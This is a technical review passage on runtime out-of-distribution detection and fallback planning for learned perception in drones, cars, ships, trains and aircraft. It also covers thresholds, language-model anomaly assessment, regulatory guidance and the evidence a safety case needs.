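The first versions left the user to choose the batch size and the threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) choose the batch size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. They measure the difference with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation. For a standard comparison of two means, with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, each group needs about $16/d^2$ samples, which is 64 for $d = 0.5$ and 400 for $d = 0.2$. A car recording 30 frames per second would collect 400 frames in 13 seconds,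 but it would need considerably longer for the test because the frames are correlated.

To set the threshold, they start from the distance between the training data and the misclassified test inputs. In a simulation where classifiers sorted driving styles into safe, moderate and dangerous, the misclassified data lay farther from the training data than the correctly classified data. Part of this difference may come from sample size, because far fewer points were misclassified and small samples differ more from the training data by chance. Even 100 values drawn from the training distribution itself have an expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.09 from it.

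Batches are suitable for detecting lasting changes, such as a dirty lens or a move to another city, but useless for detecting a single strange object, because changing one of 400 values moves the curve by at most 1/400. A car that uses SafeML would still need a gate for individual frames.

### A quick check, a slow assessment and a plan that waits for it

An alarm does not show whether the unfamiliar thing matters. Sinha and colleagues designed their robot system, AESOP, to address this problem. It first compares each new observation with a record of the robot's earlier uneventful operation. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a language model turns the list into an embedding. AESOP then computes the distance score by comparing this embedding with its nearest stored neighbors (five in most of the experiments). On a drone's onboard computer, the object detector and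 a small embedding model together took about 0.05 seconds.

If the score exceeds the threshold, the program sends a description of the scene to a larger language model. This model either lets the robot continue or picks one of several prepared responses, such as landing in a field. The model takes seconds to answer, and by then a moving drone could no longer be able to reach the field.

The planner therefore keeps several routes ready. One leads to the normal destination, and the others lead to recovery regions where the drone can safely stay. All recovery routes must start with the same commands:

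$$u^i_{t:t+K} = u^j_{t:t+K} \quad \text{for all recovery routes } i, j$$

Here $u^i$ is the sequence of commands for route $i$, and $K$ is the longest time the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this common stretch, usually slowing down, so it can still reach every region when the answer arrives. During normal flight, the first command of the normal route must also match that of the recovery routes, so that the drone always has at least one recovery route available.

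Sinha and colleagues proved that if the planner has a solution at the start, the drone stays within its physical limits and reaches the language model's chosen region within $T+1$ time steps of the alarm, where $T$ is the planning horizon. The proof assumes that the language model's answer arrives within $K$ steps and that the drone moves as the planner predicts. It does not cover whether that region is a good choice.

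In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the chosen region. An earlier planner that ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer, but in timings for the real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average speed of 2.5 meters per second, the simulated drone would fly 47 meters in 18.9 seconds. The guarantee therefore depends on how well $K$ is estimated.

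The team tested the quick check on simulated driving scenes based on real failures, such as a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights.

| What the check compares | Hazards caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| List of objects, large embedding model (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
| List of objects, small embedding model (MPNet) | 69% | 5% |
| Image, CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| Car's own detector features, Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% |
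| No comparison; GPT-4V reasons about the image | 89% | 10% |

A written list can record that a traffic light is on a truck, a relation that image embeddings often represent poorly. But the object lists in this test were guaranteed to be correct, and a real detector would make mistakes, so 95% is probably too optimistic. In separate text-based tests, storing more observations helped less and less, while accuracy rose steadily as the stored observations covered more kinds of objects and combinations. Developers should therefore collect varied experience rather than more hours on the same road.

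In a test on text descriptions of air-taxi flights, the slow assessment, done by GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, triggered a response to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. In a test with the real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and GPT-3.5 correctly let the drone land.

If the slow assessment did equally well in the example with a million frames, it would dismiss about 45,000 of the 49,995 false alarms and keep 80 of the 90 correct ones. The share of correct interventions would rise from 0.18% to 1.6%. But with 1.5 alarms per second and answers that take seconds, the system would almost always be waiting for an answer, so the quick check needs a low false alarm rate before a slower second stage can help.

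### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a later system from the same research group that does the slow work in advance. While the drone is still flying normally, FORTRESS looks for fallback locations such as empty roofs. A language model also lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, the system plans a route to one of the stored locations and avoids places whose descriptions are close to a listed danger.

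The avoidance rule reverses the usual distance score by measuring closeness to known dangers. For each danger, the developer uses safe experience to set a threshold distance that most descriptions from safe operation exceed. The rule then accepts a ladder but rejects a person on a ladder as too close to "worker injury". The preparatory queries took about 4 to 16 seconds each. After the alarm, checking the descriptions took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds.

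Ganai and colleagues also tested the rule on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. With the best embedding model, it flagged 82% of the dangerous descriptions and accepted 98% of the safe ones. The reasoning model o3-mini, prompted on the spot, flagged 95% and accepted 80%. The embedding rule had a slightly better average but missed more than three times as many dangerous descriptions. The embedding model that did best on simulated boat scenes averaged 97% there but only 73% on the robot data, so developers have to test embedding models in their own setting. The fallback locations also have to stay still, which rules out maneuvers such as merging into moving traffic.

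At sea, the fallback has to cover the time until a person takes over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites initial experiments with highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that taking control requires more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. For conventional merchant ships, surveys suggest that it can take minutes. Another study cited in the paper found that operators did worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one.

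Their system adapts AESOP to a small harbor vessel. After an alarm, a model that reads both images and text picks a short maneuver from a numbered set or keeps the vessel in place. A separate program has already checked that each maneuver stays on open water, and the operator can take over with a joystick at any time. The model is used because it can interpret things like a flag that warns of divers, which geometric rules cannot. On 40 harbor scenes, its choices agreed with people's judgements better than those of geometric rules did, and the full system worked in one trial on the water. These tests show that the approach is feasible, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

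### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is a good fallback for a robot that sorts parcels, since it only delays the work. A program that outlines livers in CT scans can leave a rejected case to a doctor, who usually has time to draw the outline by hand. In such settings, developers can set a low threshold and accept many false alarms.

Ferreira and colleagues warn that giving control back to a driver is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists both detecting people on the track and avoiding unjustified emergency braking as safety goals for driverless trains.

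An aircraft on approach cannot stop. The specification in the runway study covers distances from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08, which leaves between about 80 seconds and 2 seconds at a typical approach speed of 70 meters per second. A rejection at 3 nautical miles gives the crew time to use another source of position or to climb away and try again. A rejection just before touchdown may be more dangerous than a slightly inaccurate runway position. The gate should therefore be strict early in the approach and more tolerant near the end.

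A simple cost comparison expresses the same idea. If $p$ is the probability that the output is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of acting on a wrong output, and $C_f$ the cost of the fallback, rejecting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_e}$$

Suppose the fallback prevents the harm from an error. If an error does 100 times as much harm as using the fallback, the gate should reject outputs with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If an error does only twice as much harm, the limit is 50%. A distance score doesn't give this probability, $p$, so developers have to measure how often the classifier is wrong at each level of the score and assume a value for conditions they haven't tested.

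An unsure system can sometimes respond without stopping completely. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a system that can't tell whether it sees a car or a truck could use the broader label "vehicle". It could also switch to a backup sensor or examine the doubtful part of the scene at higher resolution. These options work best when one of the classifier's labels fits the object, as with a known object in fog.

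A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the classifier. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, warns that a shared fault in sensing, models or timing can make both the check and the fallback fail. If fog blocks the view of the camera that finds runways, a fallback that uses the same camera to look for landing sites will fail too. A fallback that relies on a stored map and satellite navigation would at least not depend on the image.

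### What regulators and standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the main source of guidance in European aviation. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA defines an operational design domain for each learned component, not only for the aircraft. They also report that authorities recommend choosing training data that represent this domain, and that EASA has stressed the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, discusses these inputs as part of safety assessment.

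The recommendation about training data matters for a distance score. Distance from the training images is a reasonable substitute for distance from the specification if the images match the specified conditions. If many of them don't, as in the original runway dataset, a new image from outside those conditions can still get a low score. Dario and colleagues removed the out-of-specification images from that dataset before training.

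EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) extends the agency's guidance to systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA's framework for giving developers little help in turning assumptions about operating conditions into evidence about a learned component. A developer who wants to use a distance score as such evidence has to build much of the argument for it independently.

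ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the risks that AI components in road vehicles pose to the behavior of the whole vehicle. According to Thomas and Conrad, these risks include insufficient outputs, systematic errors and hardware faults. It complements ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise from the limits of a function even when nothing is broken. A classifier with no label for scooter riders has this kind of limit. Thomas and Conrad call the architectural guidance in such standards generic and say that developers must fit the design to each application. They name out-of-distribution checks as one option, alongside conventional software that checks a learned component, several dissimilar networks that vote, and comparison with maps.

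Christensen and colleagues quote the International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships as requiring a system to detect whether it is still within its operational design domain. A ship that leaves its operating limits must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and the operator. People must be able to override the automation at all times, and the automation may not change the voyage plan without approval. A gate that only withholds labels would meet none of the requirements for responding once a ship leaves its limits.

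*FDA AI Medical Device Guidance*, a guide by Espinosa, the head of a consulting firm, summarizes draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2025. The draft emphasizes monitoring performance throughout a product's life and treats differences between patient groups as a safety matter. A distance score could help with this monitoring by showing that a hospital's scans have drifted away from the training data. But rejecting scans based on the score could affect one group more often than another, so a manufacturer should report rejection rates for each group.

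### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers derive requirements for each learned component from the hazards it could contribute to. Developers must also keep the case up to date during operation, when the monitor can log events that contradict the case's assumptions. Thomas and Conrad describe a German rail project, safe.trAIn, in which monitoring in operation, including out-of-distribution detection, is only one of five pillars of the safety argument. The others are suitable development processes, varied forms of redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, and testing.

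The evidence has to concern the gate and the classifier together. The system acts on a wrong output only if the classifier errs and the gate accepts:

$$P(\text{wrong output used}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{error})$$

If the classifier errs on 10% of unusual objects and the gate accepts 10% of those errors, the system uses a wrong output for 1% of unusual objects. If the gate tends to fail on the same objects as the classifier, it might accept half of the errors, which would raise the rate to 5%. The safety case should report this rate alongside any benchmark result because it is the residual hazard for unusual objects.

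The rail project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. To show with 95% confidence that a gate misses at most 1% of some type of hazard, an engineer needs 299 independent encounters without a miss, because $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05. If the gate misses once, the engineer needs 473 encounters. A thousand frames of the same mattress on the same road count as roughly one encounter, and detecting mattresses is not evidence that the gate will detect scooters.

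The case also has to show that the response comes in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), another survey, defines detection latency as the time from the start of the hazard to the first usable alert, and intervention latency as the time from that alert until the stop, fallback or human takeover takes effect. If a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour needs 0.2 seconds to confirm an alarm over several frames and 1.3 seconds to plan a response, it covers about 21 meters before it begins to brake. The survey recommends that developers also report failed handovers, unnecessary interventions and how often the fallback was available.

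Software updates can invalidate all of this evidence. A retrained classifier makes different errors, so developers have to measure again how many of them the gate accepts, even if the gate uses a separate encoder that stays the same.

No test can cover kinds of object that nobody has thought of. For those, the safety case has to rely on protection that does not depend on recognizing the object, such as a lower speed or a laser scanner that compares the distance to any solid obstacle with the braking distance. Ferreira and colleagues caution that a car would be too conservative to be useful if it stopped for everything its laser detects. A semantic distance score could help by making the car slow down for solid obstacles that are also unfamiliar. Emergency braking for an imminent collision would remain independent of the score.
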